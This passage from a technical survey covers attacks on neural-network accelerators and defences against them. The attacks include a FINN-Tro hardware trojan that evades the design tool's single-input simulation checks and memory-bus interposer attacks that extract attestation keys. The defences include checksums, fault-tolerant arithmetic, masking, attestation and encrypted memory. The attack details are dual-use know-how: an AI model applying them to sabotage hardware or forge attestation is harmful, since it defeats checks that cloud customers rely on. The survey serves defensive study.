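| Raise class 3 | Every fifth input | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise class 3 | From the fifth input on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Every fifth input | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | From the fifth input on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower class 3 | Every fifth input | 91.43% | 83.29% |
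| Lower class 3 | From the fifth input on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

In the worst results, the trojan permanently raises the score for class 3, so the accelerator gives every picture that label and is right about one time in ten.

A customer who tested the finished accelerator on 1,000 pictures would notice such a collapse immediately. The mildest configuration is harder to spot because it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.90 percentage points. An attacker could also set the counter much higher, so that the accelerator passes its tests and fails months later.

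FINN's own checks do not detect the trojan. FINN can simulate the generated circuit and compare its output with the original model's, but it tests only one input and resets the circuit each time. The trojan's counter therefore never reaches five, and the simulated circuit gives the right answer.

The extra logic is also hard to notice. The altered accelerator used at most 6.71% more lookup tables for the MNIST network and 2.50% more for the larger one, and its power use stayed within 11 milliwatts of the original. A customer would need a clean version of the same accelerator to recognise these differences.

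Trojans can also target weights as they are loaded into the accelerator. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut cite work by Warnecke and colleagues on AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit, in which a trojan in the loading circuitry intercepted selected model parameters and caused misclassifications. The trojan enlarged the circuit by only 0.24%.

FINN-Tro requires more access than most co-tenant attacks because the attacker has to control part of the customer's design software. But it doesn't require a shared chip, so renting a whole FPGA offers no protection against it.

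Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut call for stronger checks during design and plan to evaluate verification checkers, but they have not yet tested a remedy. Simulating many inputs in a row without a reset would expose a counter set to five, but would miss one set to a million unless the test ran that long. Equivalence checking, which tries to prove that the circuit matches the model for every sequence of inputs, could avoid this limit, although such proofs become difficult for large circuits. The customer would also have to run the check with software that the attacker had not altered.

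## Protections built into the victim's accelerator

A company that rents an FPGA cannot inspect its neighbours' circuits or disconnect them. It can only change its own accelerator, and the possible changes have different aims:

- Tolerating a fault means giving the right answer in spite of it.
- Detecting a fault means noticing it, so that the service can withhold a doubtful answer.
- Recovering from a fault means correcting it or repeating the work, so that the user still gets the right answer.
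- Hiding information means making the accelerator's power use depend less on its data. This doesn't prevent faults, and handling faults doesn't prevent leaks.

Networks already tolerate many small errors, and a designer can reduce the effect of large ones by capping values, one of the methods in *FT-Transformer* (2025). If a layer's outputs never exceed 10 in normal use, the circuit can reduce anything larger to 10. A weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 then does much less damage to later layers, but errors within the normal range still get through. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to prove in advance whether a network with integer weights withstands specified bit flips over a specified range of inputs.

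### Checksums over stored weights

The simplest checksum is the sum of a network's weights, which the owner stores before the service starts. If the weights are 3, −7, 12 and 5, the stored sum is 13. If an attack like Deep-Dup makes the accelerator read −7 again in place of 12, the sum becomes −6 and no longer matches the stored value.

The accelerator has to add up the weights after they reach the chip, because the copy in memory is still correct. The sum also has to cover several packages of weights, because a duplicated package is intact and would pass a check of that package alone.

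Checksums usually need extra memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing the check bits in the weights. Its hardware checker reads 16 eight-bit weights, calculates 14 check bits from the upper seven bits of all 16, and compares them with the check bits stored in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. Storing a check bit there changes a weight by at most 1 on a scale of 256.

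The checker detected every single-bit flip on a small accelerator with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers. It added 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its switching power. It needed no extra clock cycles but lengthened the slowest logic path by 2.5%, which slightly reduces the timing margin that protects against voltage drops.

The checker raises an alarm, and software makes the repair. Rahaman and colleagues also considered a circuit that corrected errors immediately, but it silently miscorrected 44% to 47% of blocks that had more errors than it could handle.

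The software uses a stronger code to protect the most important bits of the most sensitive layers. In one simulated attack, 500 chosen bit flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. In another, 160 flips lowered the score on a general knowledge test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, from 70% to 37%, and the repair restored it to 70%.

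An attacker who knows the error-correcting code can try to put more errors in one group of weights than the code can correct. In the ResNet-18 test, each group contained 24 weights and the code could correct four errors per group. The 500 flips exceeded that limit in 22 groups when neighbouring weights shared a group, but the same flips caused at most three errors in any group when a secret key scattered the weights among groups.

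An attacker who obtains the key can overload groups again, although each error then does less damage. A program that has taken over the host, as in GPUThor, might be able to read the key from memory.

The repair also cannot fix damage in layers it doesn't cover. In an ImageNet test, the code fixed every protected group in ResNet-18, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the network.

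### Checking a matrix multiplication

A weight checksum cannot detect a multiplier that gives a wrong result from correct weights. For that, designers use algorithm-based fault tolerance, which checks a whole matrix multiplication with a few extra sums. Let A contain a layer's inputs and B its weights, with each inner pair of brackets holding one row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

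The columns of the product add up to 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The accelerator can get the same totals another way. A's columns add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this pair by B gives:

(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72)

The totals agree because adding the rows before multiplying gives the same result as adding them afterwards. If a voltage drop changes 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the accelerator detects the error. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies this check to language models.

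The check takes little extra computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the check requires another million, or 0.1% more, plus some additions.

The check misses an error in B that occurred before the accelerator calculated the check. Suppose a memory error has changed the 5 in B to 9. The product is now [[23, 22], [55, 50]], and its columns add up to 78 and 72. Multiplying (4, 6) by the damaged B also gives 78 and 72, so the check passes even though 23 and 55 are wrong.

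The owner can prevent this by adding up B's rows while the weights are known to be good. The row totals are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, which should match the row totals of the product. With the damaged weight, the product's rows add up to 45 and 105, so the check fails. To pass the check, an attacker would have to change the stored totals as well.

Stored row totals also suit language models, which often process one new word at a time. When they do, A has only one row, so its column sums are the same as that row, and the first method would repeat the entire multiplication.

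*V-ABFT* (2026) locates the error with a further checksum, which multiplies each entry in a row by its column number before adding. In the original example, the correct second row gives 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143. If 43 becomes 47, both the ordinary row total and this weighted total are too high by 4. Dividing the weighted difference by the ordinary one gives 1, so the error is in column 1, and subtracting 4 corrects it. The method assumes at most one error per row, which is reasonable for accidental faults but not for an attacker who can cause many at once.

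Networks often use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault. The accelerator has to ignore differences below a threshold, which must be high enough to avoid false alarms but low enough to catch faults. *ReaLM* ignores errors that the network can tolerate, based on both their size and frequency, to avoid repeating computations unnecessarily.

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) uses a simpler check based on how large a result can be. The product of a row and a column cannot exceed the product of their lengths, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the row (3, 4) and the column (5, 7), the correct product is 43 and the limit is about 43.01, so the check would catch a change to 47 but miss a change to 40. The paper reports that the check detects faults about as well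 as V-ABFT in the layers it tested, with substantially less overhead.

Checksums also require extra memory accesses, and memory speed is already the main limit on how fast many language models run. *Not All Errors Are Equal* therefore proposes checking only selected layers, since transformers correct some errors on their own. An attacker who knew which layers were unchecked could target them.

Even a full set of these checks covers only the multiplications. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) extends the idea to the attention calculation, but Malik and colleagues' attack disturbs the final comparison of scores, after the multiplications have finished. In *Shuffled-ArgMax* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues propose shuffling that comparison, which should make a fault harder to aim.

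### Repeating the calculation

An accelerator can also run every computation twice and check that the results match. This covers the final comparison too, but roughly doubles the work. Running every computation three times and taking the majority answer also allows recovery, but takes about three times the work.

Two copies that run side by side may fail together, because a voltage drop affects both. If two identical multipliers both finish late, they could return the same outdated result, like those in Luo and colleagues' tests, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Running the copies at different times is safer, though an attacker with a sensor could try to disturb both runs. Neither arrangement detects a damaged weight that both copies use.

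If the service recovers from detected faults by repeating its work, an attacker who keeps causing them can make it repeat indefinitely, so the owner needs to limit the number of attempts. Each repeat also processes the same image again, so a co-tenant could in principle cause faults to collect several power traces of an image that the user sent only once.

### Slowing the clock when the voltage drops

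A lower voltage causes faults because signals arrive after the clock edge, so an accelerator can avoid these faults by delaying the clock edge. The simplest way is to run permanently at a lower clock speed. In Krautter and colleagues' experiment with an encryption circuit, lowering the victim's clock from 151 to 142 MHz, a 6% reduction, eliminated its frequent faults.

With adaptive clocking, the owner places a delay sensor beside the accelerator, and the clock slows only when the sensor gives a low reading. For example, if the circuit's slowest path takes 4.42 nanoseconds, it fits within the 5-nanosecond cycle of a 200 MHz clock. A voltage drop that slows the path by 20% increases its delay to 5.30 nanoseconds, which is too long. Slowing the clock to 160 MHz lengthens the cycle to 6.25 nanoseconds, so the circuit still works.

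This might slow the accelerator only slightly. The bursts in Rakin and colleagues' attack were at least 600 nanoseconds apart. If each burst made the clock run at 160 MHz for 100 nanoseconds, the accelerator would lose about 3% of its speed during the attack and none at other times.

The weakness is that the clock takes time to slow down after a low reading, so some voltage drops as short as Luo and colleagues' would be over before it did. The accelerator could still respond to the low reading by repeating the calculations from those cycles. An attacker might also keep the voltage just above the sensor's threshold, so the owner would have to test on the actual board how far the voltage can fall before errors begin.

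### Masking

Masking hides information by splitting each value into random parts, called shares, and never combining them during the calculation. For example, the accelerator can split a pixel value of 100 into 37 and 63, then split it differently next time. Real circuits let the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so either share alone looks completely random.

Linear layers are cheap to mask this way because the circuit can process each share separately. With a weight of 3:

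3 × 37 + 3 × 63 = 111 + 189 = 300 = 3 × 100

Splitting a pixel into two shares requires two multiplications instead of one. If the weights are split too, the circuit has to multiply every share of the weight by every share of the pixel.

Activation functions, which a network applies between its linear layers, are harder to mask. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. If −5 is split into shares of 7 and −12, applying ReLU to each share gives 7 and 0, which add up to 7 instead of the correct 0. The circuit must determine the sign of the total without ever calculating the total, which requires additional logic and fresh random numbers. The last step, choosing the highest score, is difficult for the same reason. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses lookup tables for both steps, which made its masked software 42% faster than earlier work.

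*MaskedNet* (2019), the first masked hardware for neural networks, took 2.8 times as long to run as the unprotected version and used 2.3 times the area. With the same increase in area, an accelerator that filled 40% of an Amazon F2 chip would grow to 92%, more than the 88% that Amazon leaves to the customer. Without masking, 200 power traces were enough for a successful attack.

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masks every operation of a binarized network, including some that *MaskedNet* protected less thoroughly. It splits individual bits instead of whole numbers, which reverses which operations are hard to mask. Addition becomes harder because of the carries, while this network's activation function becomes easy because it needs only the sign bit and a single inverter.

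The masked circuit used 5.3 times as many lookup tables and 6.8 times as many flip-flops as the original design but took only 3.5% longer. It saved time by working on 101 neurons in turn while each slow addition finished, and storing those unfinished sums accounted for most of the extra logic. The original design had only one adder and needed 2.85 million clock cycles per digit, so these figures may not apply to a fast cloud accelerator.

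Dubey and colleagues used masking to protect only the weights and loaded the input pixels unmasked. Two million power traces revealed nothing about the weights, but power use during the first layer still depended on the input image. A customer who copied this design to protect medical images would leave them exposed in the first layer, where they leak most.

*ModuloNET*, a later masked design, uses arithmetic that wraps around at a chosen number. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), it needs 42.6% fewer lookup tables and 34.2% fewer flip-flops than earlier masked circuits, at a similar speed. In software, *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that masking makes inference two to five times slower.

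An attacker who knows about the masking can try to combine measurements of both shares. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) added shuffling to make this harder. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no successful attack of this kind on a neural network.

### Parallel work, shuffling and noise

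The parallelism that makes an accelerator fast also gives its weights some protection. Brosch and colleagues built an FPGA circuit in which several multipliers apply different weights to the same input. With eight or more multipliers, they could not recover any weights from the circuit's overall power consumption, even with 100,000 traces. In an idealised calculation without measurement noise, the limit was about 15 multipliers.

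Owners can therefore make weights harder to steal by doing more work in parallel, which they usually want anyway. The protection is weaker if the multipliers process different inputs, because the attacker can average out their unrelated signals. It may also do little to protect users' pictures, because when all the multipliers process the same pixel, that pixel affects the power use of every one of them. Brosch and colleagues tested only weight recovery.

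Smaller accelerators can shuffle their work, calculating neurons or multiplications in a new random order each time. If a multiplication could happen at any of ten moments, an attacker needs roughly 100 times as many traces. Shuffling needs fewer random numbers than masking, but some of the work has to happen in sequence. Shuffling also conflicts with line buffers, which need the pixels in a fixed order.

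The secret random order can itself leak. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) mentions a later design that also protects the circuit choosing the order.

Random delays and dummy calculations add noise with less overhead, but an attacker can often realign the traces or average the noise away. Disguising the timing of activation functions added 2.8% to 11% to the running time of a layer with 4,096 neurons on a small processor, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*. Dedicated accelerators have less need for this because they can complete such functions in a fixed number of cycles, as Lee and colleagues explain.

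The owner of a finished chip cannot add masking circuits to it. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several versions of each layer for Google's Edge TPU, a small inference chip, and chooses among them at random for every inference. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. In the strongest setting, a standard test no longer detected leakage in most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. The chip cannot skip the unused versions of a convolution layer, so three versions require three times the work.

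Low-overhead defences need testing against attackers who know how they work, as the fixed pixel substitutions tried by Etim and colleagues showed. MACPruning, a 2025 defence, randomly skips multiplications involving unimportant pixels to hide which weight the circuit is using. In *Double Strike* (2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues attacked it on a microcontroller. Skipped and completed multiplications left differently shaped traces, so the attacker could tell the two apart and put the measurements back in order.

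The attack targeted the first eight weights of each neuron and recovered 96% of the important ones. A circuit with a fixed schedule would remove the telltale shapes, but Casalino and colleagues outline an attack on that version too. Skipping important pixels would reduce accuracy, so MACPruning always processes them, which leaves the weights most worth stealing with the least protection.

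## Encryption, attestation and trusted execution on accelerators

Checksums and masking protect an accelerator only if the provider loads its circuit unaltered. Someone who controls the server could load a different circuit, or copy weights and images from the memory chips. Trusted execution environments aim to prevent both attacks. They encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip, and they provide attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which device and code are running. A customer can check this evidence before sending secrets to the machine.

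### Loading an encrypted accelerator

FPGAs have long been able to load encrypted bitstreams. The owner stores a secret key in the chip and encrypts the bitstream with the same key, and the chip decrypts it internally. This suits a company that programs its own chips in a secure building before installing them somewhere risky. But a cloud customer never holds the chip and cannot tell a real FPGA from a program that imitates one.

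*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) uses digital signatures and hashes. A device signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The design involves the chip's manufacturer, the cloud provider, the accelerator's developer and the customer who owns the data, although the developer and customer may be the same company.

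1. **Device key:** The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and uses it to encrypt firmware that contains a private signing key. It publishes the matching public key.
2. **Secure boot:** When the FPGA restarts, a built-in security processor decrypts the firmware. The firmware hashes a small control program, the security kernel, and creates attestation keys for it. It then signs the hash and the new public key with the device's private key.
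3. **Attestation:** The developer's server sends a random number. The security kernel returns a signed report containing that number, its own hash and the hash of the encrypted bitstream. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
4. **Key release:** If everything matches, the developer sends the bitstream's key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the FPGA.
5. **Decryption:** The security kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads it beside the provider's shell.
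6. **Protected memory:** The developer gives the customer a key for encrypting inputs. A circuit around the accelerator, called the Shield, gets the same key in encrypted form. It decrypts data on the way in and encrypts everything on the way out.

The customer does not have to trust the provider's staff, software or shell with its data, but it does have to trust others:

| Step | Who could break the protection |
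|---|---|
| Device key | The manufacturer, which creates every chip's private key |
| Secure boot | The manufacturer, whose firmware vouches for the security kernel |
| Attestation and key release | The developer, whose server decides which devices are genuine |
| Decryption | The security kernel's programmers, although anyone can inspect their code |
| Protected memory | The developer, who designs the circuit and creates the customer's data key |

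Amazon did not allow Zhao and colleagues to install their secure boot process, so they tested it on a small local board, where it took 5.1 seconds. On Amazon's F1 machines, they tested only the Shield and assumed the earlier steps had succeeded.

### Secrecy and bitstream scanning

Encrypting a bitstream also stops the provider from scanning it. Zhao and colleagues exclude attacks on the provider from their threat model because, they argue, the shell already protects against malicious customers. This is too optimistic, since La and colleagues crashed F1 machines.

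The F1 tests did not resolve this conflict. Users following the published instructions in *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) submit the design to AWS, which could then read any key built into it.

The security kernel could scan the circuit after decrypting it, since the provider and the developer can both check the kernel's hash. However, the kernel runs on a small processor with little memory, so scanning a large design could take a long time.

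### Starting from the server's processor

*Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment that many servers already have. SGX lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system cannot read.

The enclave first proves its identity to the manufacturer, which sends it the FPGA's device key. The enclave then checks the bitstream's hash, inserts a new random secret, encrypts the result and passes it to the shell for loading. Once the circuit is running, the enclave sends it a random number, and the circuit replies with a code that it can calculate only with the secret. Loading a bitstream overwrites the whole region, so a correct reply shows that nobody has replaced part of the circuit.

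Unlike ShEF, the process therefore doesn't require the developer to take part in each deployment. It added 18.8 seconds to start-up, which normally takes a cloud machine 40 seconds or more. Nearly three-quarters of the delay came from inserting the secret with a tool that Zou and colleagues had not optimised for this purpose.

On current FPGAs, Salus cannot stop the shell from reading back the circuit it has loaded, including the secret. Only the manufacturer can fix this. Zou and colleagues propose a new version of the loading interface with readback disabled, and say that earlier designs such as ShEF have the same weakness.

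Decrypting the bitstream in an enclave could also make scanning easier, because a server processor is much faster than the one that runs ShEF's security kernel. But the customer has to trust Intel's processor as well as the FPGA.

### Delivering one circuit to many FPGAs

A developer may want to load the same accelerator design onto hundreds of FPGAs from different manufacturers. Encrypting the design's decryption key separately for each chip would require one encrypted copy per chip. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment*, instead create one encrypted copy per manufacturer, which any authorised chip from that manufacturer can decrypt with its own private key.

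Each manufacturer publishes a series of values, g₁, g₂ and so on. For a manufacturer with n chips, the developer calculates an authorisation value by adding one of these for each authorised chip j:

K = sum of g₍ₙ₊₁₋ⱼ₎

With four chips, authorising chips 1, 2 and 4 gives K = g₄ + g₃ + g₁. To authorise chip 3 as well, the developer adds g₂ to K. The encrypted key stays the same size, and other manufacturers' values do not change.

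Adding a chip took about 5 microseconds, and authenticating one took about 4.35 milliseconds. Decryption took 191 milliseconds on an older board's processor, a small delay given that it happens only when a circuit loads. If the developer removes a chip, it can still decrypt old deployments but not later ones.

The provider relays the messages but never receives the keys. Each manufacturer has to protect a master secret. Debnath and colleagues do not consider attackers who physically extract a chip's key. Their scheme protects the bitstream during delivery, but the accelerator still needs separate protection for weights and inputs.

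### Encrypting an accelerator's memory

Encryption prevents someone from reading the data in memory, but not from changing it. Accelerators commonly use counter mode, which XORs the data with a secret keystream. Flipping one encrypted bit therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so a memory error in a weight's exponent does as much damage as it would without encryption.

The accelerator detects changes to data by storing each block with a short tag calculated from the block and a secret key. ShEF's 16-byte tags add 25% to the data for 64-byte blocks but only 0.4% for 4-kilobyte blocks. Large blocks suit weights, which an accelerator reads in long runs, but intermediate results are better stored in small ones.

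An attacker could also put back an old block with its old tag, and the two would still match. ShEF prevents this by keeping an on-chip count of the writes to each block and including that count in the tag. Weights don't need counters because they never change during inference.

Tags could also catch the duplicated weights in Rakin and colleagues' attack, because the second copy would be in the wrong position and fail its check. This works only if the fault happens before the check. A voltage drop could still disturb the weights between the check and the multipliers.

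*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reduces the overhead of memory encryption by exploiting the regular way neural networks use memory. Secure encryption in counter mode requires a different value for each write to the same address. Storing these values in memory, as a general-purpose processor must, increased memory traffic by 35.3% on average in the paper's simulations. A neural network accelerator writes all of a layer's outputs the same number of times, so GuardNN can compute the values from a few on-chip counters. It increased traffic by only 2.4%, including the tags.

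GuardNN lets an untrusted server control the accelerator. None of the accelerator's instructions can output unencrypted data, so a dishonest server could make it compute incorrect results but could not read them.

| Design | Test | Running time compared with no protection | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShEF | One convolution layer on Amazon F1 | 1.20–1.35 times | No secure boot |
| ShEF | LeNet on Amazon F1 | 2.31–3.83 times | No secure boot |
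| Salus | One convolution layer on an Alveo U200 card | 1.00 times | Weights and outputs unencrypted |
| GuardNN | Four image classifiers on an FPGA | At most 1.03 times | Encryption without tags |
| GuardNN | VGG-16 in simulation | 1.05 times | No physical chip |

How much ShEF slows LeNet is uncertain. The 2022 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper summarises the overhead as 0% to 122%, but their best LeNet result is 131%. Their instructions for repeating the test list 5,073 microseconds with protection and 3,054 without, a 66% increase. All these figures are high because the accelerator has to wait while ShEF checks its weights. Replacing the tag calculation with one that could run in parallel reduced the slowdown from 3.20 to 2.31 times.

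GuardNN's results are more encouraging for large networks, but Hua and colleagues could not use attestation on their FPGA because its manufacturer didn't support it. Salus caused negligible slowdown, but Zou and colleagues encrypted only the inputs in their machine-learning tests, so this result is weak evidence of the overhead of protecting a valuable model.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Nvidia has sold GPUs with confidential computing since the H100 in 2023. On the server's processor, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the server's own software from accessing it. Nvidia's feature extends this protected environment to the GPU.

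The GPU's driver runs inside the protected virtual machine and encrypts data before sending it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data and blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory. The H100 does not encrypt data in its memory, but the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, which makes them much harder to tap than ordinary memory modules.

The GPU signs its attestation report with a key in the chip. The report lets a customer check that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and has its protections turned on. The customer needs a separate report from the server's processor to check the virtual machine. Neither report shows where the machine is, or that the model's answers are correct.

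The extra encryption should slow language models only slightly once they are running. Loading a model with eight billion 16-bit weights sends 16 gigabytes to the GPU, but a 1,000-word prompt takes only a few kilobytes. The slowdown would be greater if the model did not fit in GPU memory and the server had to keep moving weights back and forth.

According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. In May 2025, Google announced protected H100 machines for customers who run their own clusters. These products are for companies that deploy models. A chatbot's users benefit only if the company behind it runs the model this way, and they can verify the protection only if the company also lets them check the attestation.

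### Reading keys from the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on these protections that they made public in October 2025. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its slot, which let them record the encrypted data passing between the processor and DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

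The attack exploits the deterministic encryption used by Intel's and AMD's server processors. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An attacker who knows what one encrypted value means can therefore recognise it when it appears again.

To create a digital signature, a processor performs a calculation with a secret random number. The software prepares a table of intermediate results, then chooses entries using a few bits of the secret number at a time. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry and watched which one the processor read each time. If each choice reveals four bits, 64 choices reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows this number can calculate the private signing key from the signature.

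Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine by observing a single signing operation. They could then use the key to sign false reports for computers that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's software, but it does not hide the signals on the memory bus.

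The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking its GPU. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, while running a language model service without any protection. A user who checked the reports would have sent private prompts to a machine whose operator could read them.

The attacker needs physical access to a server, and control of its operating system to steer the relevant data to the memory module with the interposer. A cloud customer has neither, but a dishonest operator could have both. The risk is greatest in networks that let anyone contribute a server, including some cryptocurrency systems. In a large company's data centre, an insider would have to install the device without colleagues noticing.

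Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on the older DDR4 memory using interposers that cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). WireTap recorded encrypted data in much the same way, while Battering RAM made two addresses point to the same memory location. Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope, in a statement covering fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that a software update could not change the encryption in existing chips.

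Intel's older processors for personal computers encrypted data differently each time it was written, but they could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel's newer method can protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel dropped the older method partly because of its performance, and describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

For now, the main remedy is to check who has the machine. Intel says owners can use certificates to identify the processors they control, and some services now accept only machines in known data centres. These checks are sensible, but they require customers to trust the provider's physical security, and many customers adopted trusted execution so that they would not have to.

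ShEF and GuardNN change the encryption with each write, which avoids the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. Because neural networks use memory in regular patterns, an accelerator can do this with much less overhead than a general-purpose processor. Salus, unlike ShEF, relies on the server's processor, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key could pose as Salus's enclave, obtain the FPGA's device key from the manufacturer and decrypt the customer's accelerator.

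### What encryption and attestation leave open

Even perfect memory encryption would not stop a co-tenant with a delay sensor, because the multipliers still work on decrypted values.

| Attack | Protection from trusted execution |
|---|---|
| An operator reads the memory chips | Yes, if the encryption changes with every write |
| A provider loads a different circuit | Yes, attestation reveals it before the customer sends secrets |
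| An attacker changes weights in memory | Only with tags |
| An attacker puts back old data | Only with counters or a similar method |
| A co-tenant measures the shared voltage | No |
| A voltage drop spoils a multiplication | No |
| A neighbour times requests and data transfers | Little |
| An operator switches the machine off | No |

GuardNN and Salus both leave attacks that measure power out of their threat models. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that ShEF stops all such attacks, but it can surround an accelerator with an active fence of noise-generating circuits. They also argue that encrypting the bitstream hides details an attacker would need. Encryption may slow an attacker, but Gongye and colleagues recovered weights from a commercial accelerator whose design files were encrypted.

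GuardNN is better protected against timing attacks. Its running time and the addresses it reads depend on the network's structure, which Hua and colleagues treat as public, not on the inputs or weights. Accelerators that skip unnecessary multiplications to save time would lose this property.

Voltage faults can also make signed results wrong. GuardNN can sign hashes of the input, weights, instructions and output so a user can check how the accelerator produced an answer. If a voltage drop corrupts a multiplication, the accelerator still produces a valid signature for the wrong answer. An accelerator that needs protection against faults must therefore check its arithmetic as well.

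Trusted execution on ordinary processors has similar limits. Trusted and untrusted programs often share a processor, and *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) surveys attacks that exploit the processor's power management to bypass the isolation between them.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider compute on data without decrypting it. As a toy example, suppose a user encodes 3 as 2³ = 8 and 4 as 2⁴ = 16. The provider multiplies 8 by 16 and returns 128, which is 2⁷, so the user decodes the answer as 7. The provider has added the two numbers without decoding them. Anyone could decode these numbers, so real schemes use secret keys and add randomness.

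Running the model on users' images in encrypted form would protect them from a co-tenant as well as from the operator. The accelerator's power use would depend on the encrypted pixels, which look random without the key. The user also wouldn't need to trust the chip's manufacturer. But encryption alone would not ensure that the provider ran the right model or ran it without faults.

In secure multi-party computation, several computers instead work on random shares of the data, similar to those in a masked circuit. No computer can recover the original values unless enough of them combine their shares.

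The main obstacle is the slowdown. Hua and colleagues list slowdowns of about 100 and 1,000 times for two multi-party systems from 2020 running a small image classifier, compared with 1.05 times for GuardNN. At those ratios, a language model that normally replies in ten seconds would take about 17 minutes with one multi-party system and almost three hours with the other.

Those systems are now six years old and ran on ordinary processors. Hua and colleagues also cite a proposed chip that would reduce homomorphic inference to hundreds of milliseconds. In 2021, however, Zhao and colleagues judged homomorphic encryption too computationally demanding for most real applications. It is most useful when the model is small, the data is sensitive and users can wait for an answer, as with a simple medical classifier.
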